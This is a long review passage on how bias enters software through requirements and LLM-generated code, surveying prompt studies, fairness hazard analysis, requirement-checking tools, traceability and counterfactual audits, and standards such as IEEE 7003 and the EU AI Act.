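When Rabbi and colleagues asked models to think step by step and "ensure fairness", GPT-3.5's score rose from 60.6% to 72.7% and codechat-bison's from 40.1% to 55.5%. Also telling the model that it was a fair and impartial developer raised Claude 3 Haiku's score from 36.3% to 48.8%. Only CodeLlama improved, by about three points. The paper reports almost no change for Claude with the step-by-step request alone, but this may be a copying error, because the figures match in every category those it gives elsewhere for Claude without the request.

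Specific wording works much better. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had GPT-4o write 100 functions for each of several versions of a request. They called a function biased if changing one protected attribute changed the result for more than 10% of people.

| Instruction to the model | Credit risk, by sex | Income, by sex | Reoffending, by race |
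|---|---|---|---|
| Use all the attributes | 62% | not tested | not tested |
| Choose the essential ones | 21% | 78% | 7% |
| Say what the task needs, then choose | 1% | 36% | 80% |
| The same, with the protected attribute named | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the model to use all the available data, as a busy manager might easily do, tripled the share of credit functions that depended on sex. Asking the model to think first about what the task needs helped in two cases and made the third far worse. Naming the protected attribute brought the score to zero in all nine tests, including six not shown here. Bui and colleagues also found that general instructions to avoid bias were ineffective, and that a specific ban combined with step-by-step reasoning helped most.

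A score of zero here means that the attribute itself hardly affects what the code does. Other data can still reveal who belongs to which group, as the bank's postcodes did. A requirement that names sex also doesn't protect people whom the code disadvantages by marital status. The transport requirement is stronger because it lists the factors the code may consider and excludes all others.

Rabbi and colleagues built a tool around the same rule. One copy of GPT-3.5 lists the facts that the task requires and forbids the use of any others, and a second copy writes the code from that list. GPT-3.5 did not reliably follow this written requirement, and 48.4% of programs were still biased. Automated reviewers then checked the code against the requirement, and three rounds of review and rewriting reduced the share to 16.9%. Nearly all the remaining bias concerned employment status.

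The same researchers simulated a whole team, with copies of GPT-3.5 as requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester. The full team's bias score was 24.5%, and telling every member to consider fairness raised it to 31.1%. The paper says that removing the requirements engineer alone raised the score to 37.0%, but that run had no tester either, so it should be compared with the 20.8% for the team missing only the tester. The difference still suggests that writing requirements first reduces bias, even when a model writes them. Removing the architect and tester gave 33.1%, so some of the benefit may come from any kind of planning before coding.

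### How far the results apply to newer models

The 343 tasks first appeared in *Bias Unveiled* (2024), and the range of 28.3% to 60.6% still comes from models of that period. Other tests have covered some newer models, including GPT-5 Mini, which Bui and colleagues tested. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models, including three from the Qwen3 family, on FairCoder tasks, using requests that did not mention fairness.

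When the models reasoned before coding, the average share of biased programs fell from 64% to 40%. The effect varied widely. Qwen3-32B's share fell from 56% to 7%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 60% to 64%. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the checker looks for rules that add or subtract points for a group and counts a program with no such rule as unbiased, even if it is useless. CodeLlama 7B's share of biased programs fell from 78% to 21%, but its code quality score fell from 0.47 to 0.14. Qwen3-32B's quality score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.47.

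None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so their percentages are not current failure rates. Newer models may guess better, and they can ask a question before writing code. The benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of asking because they require code immediately.

### When the developer's identity changes the code

A request can also contain information that should make no difference. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave two models purely technical programming puzzles along with one of 18 descriptions of the developer, which varied in nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a neutral request, the descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate by an average of 1.54 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B did 3.4% to 5.7% better with every description.

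GPT-OSS-120B improved with every developer description, so some of the effect may come from adding background text. To show that a model serves some developers worse, researchers need to compare the descriptions with each other. Differences in style and maintainability were negligible, and security flaws showed no systematic pattern. The evidence therefore supports the view that a developer's stated identity has a small effect on whether code works, and that the direction of the effect depends on the model. The puzzles came with complete specifications, so the study doesn't show whether a developer's identity affects how a model fills gaps in requirements.

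### The case for using models

People leave gaps too, and a model could help an analyst find them. *LLMREI* (2025) presents a chatbot that conducts requirements interviews and made about as many errors as human interviewers in 33 simulated interviews. Its designers think it is most promising for projects with many stakeholders. At the clinic, a written chat available at any hour could reach the deaf patients and the night-shift workers who would miss a morning workshop. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) proposes using models to help people with little technical knowledge turn their needs into user stories, which they can check immediately.

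Models can also compare an analyst's notes with what people said. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) describes a method for finding requirements that an interviewer missed, or added without support in the transcript. For example, the method might show that no patient asked the clinic to phone. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) goes further by inferring needs that people only implied and linking them to the relevant passages. On average, experts thought 75% of these inferred requirements could usefully automate work or save time. This is encouraging, but requirements that save staff time don't necessarily help include patients.

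Checking for missing stakeholders is probably the safest use. If a model suggests an irrelevant group, the analyst loses a few minutes, whereas a simulated patient's wrong answer can end up in the specification. An analyst can ask a model which patients might be unable to take a call, then ask those patients what would work instead. The tool in *The Empty Chair* generates personas to raise perspectives missing from a discussion. None of these studies measured how many excluded groups a model finds compared with an analyst working alone.

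## How can biased requirements be found before a system is built?

A language model can suggest people an analyst has overlooked, but a suggestion has no effect until someone turns it into a requirement and the team agrees to build it. Several methods aim to make this happen before development starts. Depending on the method, the analyst begins with the people a system will affect, a diagram of an organisation's process, or the text of its user stories.

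### Requirements that name who needs them

Software often suits some ways of solving problems better than others. Margaret Burnett and colleagues based their GenderMag method, published in 2016, on five differences between users that tend to cluster by gender: why they use technology, how they gather information, how confident they are with computers, how they feel about risk, and how they like to learn a new tool. A team takes one task, such as booking an appointment, and goes through it as a persona with particular traits. At each step, the team asks whether this person would know what to do next, and it lists the points where the design would fail them. The team can work from sketches of the screens, before anyone writes code. But a walkthrough of the screens will reveal little about a prediction target that users never see.

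*AI for All* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2023) adapts user stories to cover diversity and inclusion. It draws 23 themes, such as accessibility and data privacy, from 48 academic papers and a collection of published guidelines. An analyst works through the themes and writes stories that follow two rules. Each story must mention a protected attribute, either in the role ("a non-binary user of the system") or in the required behaviour, and the project's owner must have control over everything it requires. At the outpatient clinic, "As a deaf patient, I want a text message instead of a call, so that I can keep my appointment" follows both rules. A story that requires the government to train more interpreters would break the second.

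Four experts wrote stories about what people might need from two invented systems. One used facial recognition to admit employees to an office and record their hours, and the other was a voice assistant for medical staff. The experts' stories include needs that a team could easily miss. A woman who wears a niqab wants the office system to recognise her from her eyes alone, and a health professional with a stammer wants the assistant to follow instructions accurately. When GPT-4 wrote stories for the office system, it mostly covered familiar attributes such as race, religion and disability, while the experts also thought of delivery workers carrying large boxes.

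A story can follow both rules and still not include anyone who had been left out. In one of the experts' stories, a manager wants detailed reports on the team's movements during working hours. The paper lists this under the attribute "occupation", though the employees might call it surveillance. For the medical assistant, the paper prints 18 stories by the experts and GPT-4, and none takes a patient's point of view. The trial showed that four specialists could write such stories in two sessions, but it did not test whether developers would build better software from them.

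### Asking people what could go wrong

Tantalaki and colleagues designed ECHO to collect people's expectations of harm. A team supplies an area of use, a list of biases and a list of possible harms. A language model proposes stakeholders, and the team keeps the most relevant ones. The model then drafts a short scenario for each bias, and the team combines each scenario with each stakeholder. Participants read the scenarios and choose up to two harms for each. The output is an "ethical matrix" with a row for each stakeholder, a column for each bias and the most common answers in the cells.

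ECHO's list of biases starts with data collection, but it includes measurement bias, which covers the use of a poor proxy. A scenario for the insurer's care programme could describe how the software ranks patients by predicted spending, and include a question about how this might affect someone who gets less care than others for the same illness.

In the trial, 251 students, mostly in computer science and related subjects, attended a one-hour lecture and then each judged two scenarios about medical diagnosis or hiring. The researchers pooled the students' answers with GPT-4's. For a diagnostic system that relied on a poor proxy, 63% of respondents expected worse health for patients, and 79% expected stereotyping of the patients' social group.

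The researchers also produced a second matrix, which highlights harms that participants linked to one bias more often than to the others. It is less reliable because each scenario received only about 16 responses. Only one of the eight main statistical tests met the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers used a looser threshold of 10% because the study was exploratory and the sample small. The matrix links unrepresentative hiring data to "technology-facilitated violence" against the software's developers, a harm that 12% of respondents chose. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that some participants chose this harm for scenarios that contained no violence.

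An organisation could run a smaller version of ECHO in an afternoon, ideally with patients or job applicants instead of students. But somebody has to suspect a bias before they can write a scenario about it. If nobody at the insurer has questioned the use of spending, nobody will ask participants about it. ECHO is therefore better at showing whom a suspected bias would hurt than at finding one nobody has suspected.

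### Fairness Hazard Analysis

Safety engineers look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, before they build a machine. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* applies the same idea to unfair treatment by people, rules and software. The method has four steps:

- **Define the system.** Analysts interview the staff who run a process and draw a diagram of its activities, decisions, people and software. The staff then correct the diagram.
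- **Identify hazards.** The analysts go through the diagram and ask how each step could treat somebody unfairly. The eight causes of fairness debt, including requirements bias, serve as prompts.
- **Assess each hazard.** They describe its consequences, find the first later decision it would affect, and rate its impact and likelihood.
- **Plan mitigations.** For each hazard, they write a requirement that would prevent the unfair treatment, detect it or compensate for it.

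A hazard's risk is determined by its impact and likelihood ratings. An impact of "none" means a difference in treatment is intentional and justified. "Low" means minor unfairness to a few people, "moderate" means a disadvantage that influences at least one decision, and "high" means a substantial effect on people's opportunities. "Critical" means structural unfairness that may break the law. Likelihood is rated "rare" (in exceptional circumstances), "possible", "likely" or "systemic" (built into the rules of the process).

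| Risk | Ratings that produce it |
|---|---|
| None | No impact, whatever the likelihood |
| Low | Low impact that is rare or possible; moderate impact that is rare |
| Medium | Low impact that is likely or systemic; moderate impact that is possible; high or critical impact that is rare |
| Medium-high | Moderate impact that is likely; high impact that is possible |
| High | Moderate impact that is systemic; high impact that is likely; critical impact that is possible or likely |
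| Critical | High or critical impact that is systemic |

Suppose an employer orders software to rank CVs and requires it to favour years of continuous service, as in the ISO/IEC example. An analyst might fill in one row of the hazard table as follows (the ratings are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Process step | Setting the criteria for ranking CVs |
| Hazard | The criteria reward continuous service |
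| Consequence | Qualified people who took a break to care for someone rank lower |
| First decision affected | Choosing whom to interview, because recruiters read only the top 20 CVs |
| Impact | High |
| Likelihood | Systemic |
| Risk | Critical |
| Mitigation | The software shall give the same score to CVs that differ only in a career break, unless a reviewer from outside the recruitment approves a written reason |

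The employer can correct the problem only before the first decision it affects. Once the recruiters have chosen the top 20 applicants to interview, a fair interview cannot help a carer ranked 35th.

The ratings depend on judgement. An analyst who rated the impact "moderate" and the likelihood "likely" would get a medium-high risk. A manager who believes that the job needs continuous service could rate the impact "none", so no mitigation would be needed. The human resources director at one company in the study argued similarly that an introvert is not qualified for a job that requires an extrovert. The method makes the manager record the reason, but somebody else still has to judge whether it is a good one.

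Likelihood ratings could also understate harm to small groups. If one applicant in 200 uses a screen reader, an analyst might call a hazard to screen-reader users "rare", even though it would shut out all of them. A team can avoid this by rating how likely the harm is for applicants in that group.

#### Two focus groups and two employers

The researchers first presented the method to 12 academics in two focus groups of about two hours each, using an invented recruitment process in which three analysts had found eight hazards. The participants found the method clear and liked that it covered people as well as software. They also called the ratings subjective and asked how analysts could find biases they didn't already know about.

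Two researchers then applied the method to real recruitment at a machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a Swiss university school with about 150. Each employer gave a two-hour interview, answered follow-up questions by email and discussed the results in a feedback session.

| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Activities and decision points in the diagram | 45 | 70 |
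| Hazards found | 15 | 14 |
| Share of process elements affected | about 27% | about 17% |
| Found by both analysts independently | 7 | 6 |
| Found by only one analyst | 8 (2 and 6) | 8 (3 and 5) |

The hazards include job descriptions written to suit a favoured candidate, reviewers who prefer familiar backgrounds, and advertisements that reach some groups better than others. The percentages measure how widely the hazards were spread across the process, not how unfair it was. They also depend on how finely the analysts divided the diagram.

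The overlap between the analysts gives a rough idea of how much they missed. If two people search independently and find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards, with $m$ in common, a standard estimate of the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

At the manufacturer, one analyst found 9 hazards and the other found 13, with 7 in common. This gives an estimated total of about 17, two more than they found together. At the university, the estimated total is 16.5, compared with 14 found. These estimates assume that every hazard is equally easy to find. Both analysts probably noticed the obvious ones, so the true totals may be higher. A single analyst would have found only 9 or 13 of the hazards at the manufacturer, so a second analyst is well worth adding.

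The employers' staff corrected some of the results. The university rejected one hazard, a lack of oversight, because a manager already had to approve each stage of hiring a professor. Its staff also raised a problem the analysts had missed, involving informal personnel arrangements outside the official process. The manufacturer's director agreed that the layout of a CV could sway reviewers, but refused to require a standard application form because it would make the first contact with candidates impersonal.

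Neither employer used a model to rank candidates, so none of the 29 hazards concerns a prediction target. The analysts proposed a mitigation for every hazard regardless of its risk, so the study did not test whether the risk ratings help a team set priorities. No job applicants gave feedback. The employers did not implement the mitigations for the study, and the paper states that it does not establish whether the mitigations would make recruitment fairer.

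### Scanning user stories automatically

A hazard analysis takes several people many hours, while software can read a user story almost instantly. *ReFAIR* (Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that reads a story and lists personal characteristics the team should check for unfair treatment. The tool first classifies the story into one of 34 areas of use, such as education or finance, and identifies the machine learning tasks it might involve, such as sorting customers into similar groups. It then recommends the sensitive characteristics that researchers have associated with both that area and those tasks. These associations come from a survey of more than 250 datasets used in fairness research.

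In the paper's example, a marketer wants to find customers with similar preferences. ReFAIR classifies this user story as finance and marketing, and recommends considering age, gender, geography, race, sex and working activity. Disability is not on the list, so a team that relied on it could easily overlook customers who need a screen reader.

ReFAIR identified areas of use with an F1 score of 97% and machine learning tasks with 90%. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of right labels that the tool finds. ChatGPT wrote all 12,401 stories in the test after the researchers told it which area and technique to write about, so the scores measure how well ReFAIR recovers the subject of a generated story. Without being told where the stories came from, 150 practitioners rated a sample of 375 as realistic, but stories from real projects may still be messier.

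Ferrara and colleagues count a recommendation as correct whenever the area and tasks are correct, because it then matches the lists. Their evaluation could not show whether a characteristic missing from the lists matters, or whether the story is unfair. "Find the patients who will cost the most" and "find the patients who are sickest" both concern healthcare and would probably involve the same task. ReFAIR would then recommend the same characteristics for both, although only the first story contains the insurer's mistake. The tool is useful as a low-effort reminder of which groups to compare, and a team should add to its list.

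### What the research catalogue leaves out

*A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering* (Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, 2024) collects 28 practices from 135 papers. Only three apply to the requirements stage, compared with seven for data preparation. The paper illustrates each one with COMPAS, the American tool that scores defendants.

A team can find out what fairness requires through interviews, surveys, focus groups or experiments. In the COMPAS illustration, the team interviews legal and domain experts, but no defendants. A team can also make fairness a second objective. For example, it could choose the model that minimises $E + \lambda D$, where $E$ is the model's prediction error, $D$ is how strongly its predictions depend on skin colour, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to fairness. Choosing $\lambda$ forces the team to say how much accuracy it would give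 up. But if the model learns from arrest records, $E$ still measures error in predicting arrests, so the target can still be biased.

The third practice is to reconstruct the design of an existing product and look for the causes of discrimination before replacing it. This could help a hospital that is about to replace its care-management software, if the manufacturer discloses enough about the design. It is of little use to a team building something new.

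Voria and colleagues describe the practices researchers have proposed but do not rank them by how well they work. The requirements practices come from 16 papers. Seven are experience reports, five propose solutions, three evaluate solutions and one is philosophical.

### Warning signs from practitioners

Developers use the term "code smell" for a pattern that suggests a deeper problem, such as duplicated code. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* extends the idea to unfairness. In mid-2024, researchers collected the views of 25 professionals on four projects at one Brazilian company, mostly in interviews of 17 to 35 minutes. They also followed internal chat groups and read test documents from one project.

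Of the six warning signs, context oversimplification is one of the most closely related to requirements. It means developing a system for simpler conditions than those in which people will use it. One participant described training a model on pictures of people in front of a plain background that contrasts with their clothes and skin. The model would then fail in a crowded shopping centre. The paper treats this mainly as a problem with training data, but a requirement could prevent it. If a specification says that sign-language software must work in a busy hospital corridor, plain backgrounds don't match the specification, and a tester has grounds to reject a model trained only on them.

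"Individual diversity unawareness" means treating users as if they were alike, and the paper links it directly to requirements that don't represent the intended audience. "Homogeneous team composition" means that nobody on the team has the experience needed to question an assumption. The other three signs concern data, performance measures and testing, but one of the testing examples, a form without the fields some people need to state their social identity, is a missing requirement.

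The interviewers explicitly asked about requirements bias, but none of the six signs is specific to requirements. Practitioners may notice a gap in the requirements only when it shows up in the data or the tests. The company, number of projects and number of interviewees match those in an interview study of team diversity by some of the same researchers. The two papers probably draw on the same group of people, so they should not count as independent evidence.

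Checking for a warning sign takes very little effort, but nobody in this study measured how often projects with or without these signs went on to treat people unfairly. A team should therefore investigate any sign it finds, but not assume that a project without them is fair.

### What standards bodies ask for at the start

Official guidance is broader and less detailed. Clause 8.2 of the ISO/IEC technical report on bias sets out tasks for teams at inception, when an organisation decides what to build. These are to identify stakeholders, involve experts from several disciplines, consider laws and other external requirements as well as the organisation's own goals, document data sources and set acceptance criteria. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 specification for treating unwanted bias in classification and regression, also covers stakeholders' needs and acceptance criteria at this stage, and links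 the work to risk management. A technical specification can set requirements that an organisation can claim to meet, while a technical report only offers information.

NIST, the US standards agency, published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270) in 2022. The report distinguishes systemic, human and statistical bias, and argues that work on data and algorithms alone neglects the first two. Its recommendations include involving the people a system may affect and assessing the system's likely impact on them.

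At the clinic, this guidance would lead the team to list patients as stakeholders and look up disability law, but they would still have to discover for themselves that some patients cannot take a voice call.

### Do these methods make systems fairer?

The trials of ECHO, Fairness Hazard Analysis, ReFAIR and the user-story template tested whether people could use the method, whether its output seemed plausible, or whether software could sort text correctly. None of them compared how systems built with and without the method treated people after deployment.

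GenderMag has stronger evidence of this kind. In *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design* (2019), Mihaela Vorvoreanu and colleagues used it to find problems in an academic search tool. In laboratory tests, women had more trouble than men with the original design, and the gap disappeared after a redesign. The study was small and tested a user interface, so it is weak evidence about systems that decide who gets a loan or a place in a care programme. For those systems, the most relevant evidence is still the comparison of targets by Obermeyer and colleagues, who used existing records to show how much a different requirement would change who is selected.

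Because the evidence is limited, critics can reasonably object that a checklist or workshop will become a formality. A company can hold a workshop, file the hazard table and build what it had already planned. Consultations such as Ofqual's carry the same risk. The depth of review also differed between the two employers in the hazard study. The manufacturer's feedback session lasted 30 minutes and involved one director, who thought nothing was missing. The university's lasted two hours and involved two managers, who corrected more of the analysis and added a problem of their own. Two cases cannot show that the extra time made the difference, but both employers could truthfully say they had completed a fairness hazard analysis.

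Findings about biased requirements should have consequences. For example, a requirement that career breaks not affect an applicant's score can become an acceptance criterion. A tester submits pairs of CVs that differ only in a break, and the employer refuses the software if the scores differ. It also helps if the person who approves exceptions doesn't report to the project's manager, and if the team records which hazards it rejected and why, so that someone can find them later. Applicants or patients should also see the list of hazards, because they have the least reason to approve it quickly.

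A workshop can be useful even if it doesn't change the specification. The manufacturer's director said the analysis had raised topics that needed more thought, and the university's staff realised that some of their routine practices already protected candidates. Those results are worth a few hours of staff time, as long as nobody presents the workshop as proof that the system is fair.

A small team with little time would do best to ask affected people about its assumptions, then go through the process with a second analyst. If the system will make predictions, the team should also compare who would be selected under two or three possible prediction targets, because conversation alone is unlikely to reveal, for example, that one group costs less to treat for the same illness.

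## How can an unequal outcome be traced back to the decision behind it?

Even a careful search before development will miss some biased requirements, and many teams never look for them. The bias may then go unnoticed until the system is in use, when one group turns out to be less likely than another to get a loan, an interview or a place in a care programme. To correct the bias at its source, a team needs a record of the decisions that shaped the system and a way to test which of them caused the difference.

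### From a nurse's remark to a monitored gap

An analyst can follow a requirement's trace links backward to find who asked for it and why, or forward to find everything that would have to change if the requirement changed.

Suppose the insurer had kept such a record for its care programme and had also monitored who got the 200 places. These entries are invented.

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder's statement | A nurse in an interview: "We should reach the sickest people before they end up in hospital." |
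| Goal | Offer places to the members with the greatest health needs |
| Decision | Measure need by next year's spending (approved by the programme manager) |
| Reason | The insurer has claims data for every member |
| Rejected alternatives | Number of chronic conditions (diagnosis codes arrive months late); nurses' assessments (too expensive) |
| Assumption | Equally ill members cost about the same |
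| Requirement | List the 200 members with the greatest health needs, as measured by next year's spending |
| Data and code | Last year's claims; the script that trains the model to predict spending |
| Acceptance test | Predicted spending is within 5% of actual spending in each group |
| Monitoring | 20% of group A and 0% of group B have a place |

An analyst who notices the gap can trace it back to the requirement, the decision to use spending, and the assumption behind that decision. Medical records would show that the insurer spends less on equally ill patients in group B, so the assumption is false. The analyst can then reconsider the rejected alternatives. If diagnosis codes now arrive within a week, for example, the old objection to counting chronic conditions no longer holds. The analyst can also follow forward links from the false assumption to the acceptance test, which would otherwise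 keep passing models that predict spending well.

The number 200 needs an entry of its own, because it came from the budget and not from the nurse.

Teams most often lack the links from a requirement back to its origin. In *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) drew on studies involving more than 100 practitioners and found that most of the problems people attributed to poor traceability came from inadequate links to what happened before the specification. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles published between 1992 and 2022 and concluded that researchers have studied these links much less than links to code. A team with excellent links to code could prove that the insurer's software implements the requirement, but not explain why spending is in the requirement.

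Newer proposals try to adapt traceability to AI. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) describes a plan that would combine two existing methods. AMDiRE divides requirements work into linked documents on why a system exists, what it must do and how it will do it. PerSpecML guides a team through 60 concerns that arise in machine learning projects. The combination is untested. Its worked example is a platform for screening job applications. Fairness comes up as a concern when data scientists train the model, but none of the sample entries in the linked documents covers it. Applicants are also missing from the list of people the team consults.

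### Finding conflicts in a process diagram

People have to update trace links by hand and often forget, so some researchers want software to follow a fairness requirement from its text into the design and the code. Checks on design diagrams already do part of this.

*A Semi-Automated BPMN-based Framework for Detecting Conflicts between Security, Data-Minimization and Fairness* (Ramadan, Strüber and colleagues) describes a way to find requirements that cannot all be met. Analysts draw a diagram of an organisation's process and label its steps with requirements for security, fairness and data minimisation, which means collecting and exposing as little personal data as possible. Software then checks the diagram against 143 patterns that indicate a conflict or a possible conflict. Only three of the patterns involve fairness.

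One of them concerns hidden data. Let $P$ be the protected data for a decision, $E$ the data that the decision may legitimately use, and $H$ the data that another requirement hides from it. The requirements conflict if

$$(P \cup E) \cap H \neq \emptyset.$$

In the paper's example, a hospital decides who will receive a donated organ. The decision must be fair with respect to insurance type and may take age into account, but a privacy requirement hides both. Nobody could then check whether other data, such as a patient's address, were standing in for insurance type. The bank had a similar conflict because its lawyers forbade staff to record ethnicity, which its testers needed.

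Another pattern detects unfairness that passes from one decision to the next. A health insurer might be allowed to use gender to set a customer's tariff, but not to set the rate at which it reimburses bills. If the tariff determines which customers go through the reimbursement decision, gender still affects reimbursement. An analyst who examined each decision separately could easily miss this.

The researchers tried the method on a process based on remote consultations at an Italian children's hospital. They found 9 definite conflicts and 21 possible ones by hand. Their prototype found 8 of the 9 definite conflicts and all 21 possible ones. It missed the organ-allocation conflict because it did not yet include the fairness patterns, so this trial supports the method for security and privacy but not for fairness. The researchers also asked 30 people, mostly students, to find conflicts without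 the tool, and only 17% correctly identified a definite one.

### Checking whether a design treats people alike

*MBFair* (Ramadan, Konersmann and colleagues, 2025) checks software designs for individual fairness, which requires the same decision for two people who differ only in protected characteristics. The designs are in UML, a standard set of diagrams for describing software. Engineers first mark the protected characteristics and any data that might reveal them. The tool then generates statements in temporal logic, a notation for what can and cannot happen over a sequence of steps, and a program checks them against the design.

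For a lending system, one statement might be that a 70-year-old applicant can never reach the step "approved". If that is true but an otherwise identical 40-year-old can reach it, the design discriminates by age, and the engineers can find the branch responsible before anyone writes code.

The researchers applied MBFair to a bank, a delivery service and a loan system. In a user study, analysts who worked without it had a 46% chance of overlooking real discrimination. But MBFair works only for software built from if-then rules, not for machine learning. It also checks only individual fairness, so it cannot test a requirement such as equal opportunity. At the insurer, it could correctly show that the rules around the model never mention a patient's group, but this would not reveal the bias.

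*Data Protection Assurance by Design* (Ramadan, 2020) had already combined the conflict check and an earlier version of the fairness analysis with automatic trace links between process diagrams and software designs. The thesis leaves group fairness and traceability in older or changing systems to future work.

### The 2025 proposal

In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) want to extend these checks into a continuous process that runs from the law to automated tests. They argue that a good fairness requirement must state whom it protects, which characteristics should not affect the decision, which data the system may use even if groups fare differently as a result, and which definition of fairness applies. Engineers struggle to write such requirements because the necessary knowledge is scattered across laws,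 research papers and individual experts.

The proposed remedy is a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and the relations between them that software can search. If a bank wanted to protect applicants from age discrimination, an engineer might learn from the graph that income can reveal age. A template, a sentence with blanks, would help the engineer write the requirement "The system shall give the same decision to applicants who differ only in age." Software would turn this sentence into a rule and attach it to the design. In the paper's own example, a loan system sends applicants with incomes above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. Checking the design against the rule would flag that branch, and tests would run whenever a developer changed the code.

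| Part | What existed in 2025 | What the paper plans |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | A simplified sketch | A glossary, a general graph that includes legal rules, and graphs for particular fields |
| Template | MASTER, a general template for requirements | A version for fairness |
| Machine-readable rules | Nothing for this route | Rules generated from the completed template |
| Links to design models | MBFair, for if-then software | Automatic links from requirements to designs and code, and checks on the software around a machine learning model |
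| Automated tests | General tools such as GraphWalker | Fairness tests that run after every change |
| Test data | No dataset | Synthetic data that imitate real patterns |

Other researchers have built part of this route. *How Fair Are We?* presents MODNESS, a tool that turns a user's definition of fairness into code. Its developers have tried it on social, financial, software development and connected-device examples. Someone still has to choose a suitable definition.

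The main argument for a knowledge graph is its success in security engineering, where finding a flaw in an encryption method can trigger updates to every requirement that relies on that method. Fairness is harder to store this way because, unlike an encryption flaw, it depends on context. Using income may be legitimate in lending and unacceptable elsewhere, and people disagree about when it is acceptable.

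The planned graph would also draw on research and law rather than on what stakeholders told an analyst. It could flag the insurer's use of spending if an expert had already recorded that spending understates need in group B, but it would not show who chose spending or why.

### Changing one requirement and rebuilding

A trace shows which decisions fed into an outcome, but not how much difference each one made. To find out, an auditor can change one requirement, rebuild everything that depends on it, keep everything else the same and compare the new results with the original ones. This is a counterfactual audit, because it estimates what would have happened if the team had decided differently.

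The auditor should decide in advance how to measure disparity and which people to compare, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure later. The rejected alternatives in the record are good candidates for the change because they were real options for the team. The auditor can follow the forward links to see what to rebuild. A new target requires new training labels, a new model and a new cut-off, while a new capacity changes only the cut-off. If training involves randomness, the auditor should also retrain the original model several times, because the disparity can shift slightly between runs.

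At the insurer, two decisions are worth varying. The table shows the gap in selection rates between the groups, which have 1,000 members each.

| | 200 places | 400 places |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by spending | 20 points (20% of A, 0% of B) | 0 points (20% of each) |
| Rank by need | 0 points (10% of each, on average) | 0 points (20% of each) |

Changing either the target or the capacity alone removes the whole 20-point gap. If the auditor credited each decision with the full effect of changing it, the two effects would add up to 40 points, so the auditor can't attribute a separate share of the gap to either decision. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, averages a decision's effect over every order in which the auditor could make the changes. It would assign 10 points to each decision, but this is only a rule for dividing the total.

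Still, the remedies are not equally good. Ranking by need keeps the average gap at zero for any number of places. Ranking by spending closes the gap at 400 places but leaves a gap of 10 points at 300 or 500. But only a larger programme helps more of the sickest patients. With 200 places, 200 of the 400 sickest patients miss out under either ranking, and ranking by need just divides them equally between the groups.

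The three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained to predict different targets were an audit of this kind on real data.

### Which stage to suspect

The pipeline-aware approach in algorithmic fairness research is a broader version of the same idea. As Black and colleagues describe it, a team that finds an unfair gap lists the choices at every stage that could have contributed, from how it formulated the problem to how people use the system. The team then tries alternatives and repeats the process until the result is acceptable.

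It is difficult to guess which decision caused an unequal outcome. The 37 students in Black and colleagues' classroom exercise had just heard a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm. A group that studied child welfare still concluded that a tool had harmed Black communities because it offered only three racial categories, although the researchers could see no plausible way for this to have caused the harm. Several groups blamed "biased data" and recommended collecting more, which is too vague to act on. A trace record would have given the students a list of actual decisions to test, though not the answer itself.

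The investigators of Upstart's lending model tested many combinations of input data instead of guessing, but they did not vary any other stage of the model's development. Black and colleagues suspect that a search across all stages could have found a fairer model sooner. If such a search finds a model that performs equally well and discriminates less, a company in the United States may be legally required to adopt it. Auditors can also avoid some of the legal risk of adjusting a model by race by using protected attributes only to compare finished models.

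Changing one decision at a time can miss a cause as well as count it twice. Suppose the bank's model uses both ethnicity and postcode, and the bank approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 30%. The repayment rates and postcodes from the earlier example then give the following results.

| Data in the model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity and postcode | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
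| Ethnicity only | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Postcode only | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

An auditor who removed only the postcode would conclude that it made no difference. Removing only ethnicity would account for 20 of the 100 points. The other 80 disappear only when the auditor removes both, because either one can do most of the other's work. (Approving everybody would be a terrible lending policy, since 1,300 of the 2,000 loans would go unpaid, but it does reveal the cause.)

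Testing every combination of decisions soon becomes impractical. Ten decisions with two options each have 1,024 combinations, although an auditor could test each change alone and each pair of changes with 55 rebuilds. Trace links also help the auditor choose which combinations to test, because decisions that feed the same step are the most likely to interact.

### What standards and the EU AI Act require teams to record

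Two voluntary standards from IEEE, the engineers' association, cover much of the record an auditor needs. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. An organisation that follows it asks stakeholders what they value, turns those values into requirements and provides backward traceability by keeping a register that links the two. IEEE 7003-2024 deals specifically with algorithmic bias. An organisation that follows it keeps a "bias profile", which documents the affected people, the data, the risks and the team's decisions throughout the system's life.

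The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants or scoring creditworthiness, to document some of the decisions behind them. Under Annex IV, providers must record the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people the system will be used on. They must also state what the system optimises and explain any trade-offs they made to comply with the law. Article 10 also covers assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

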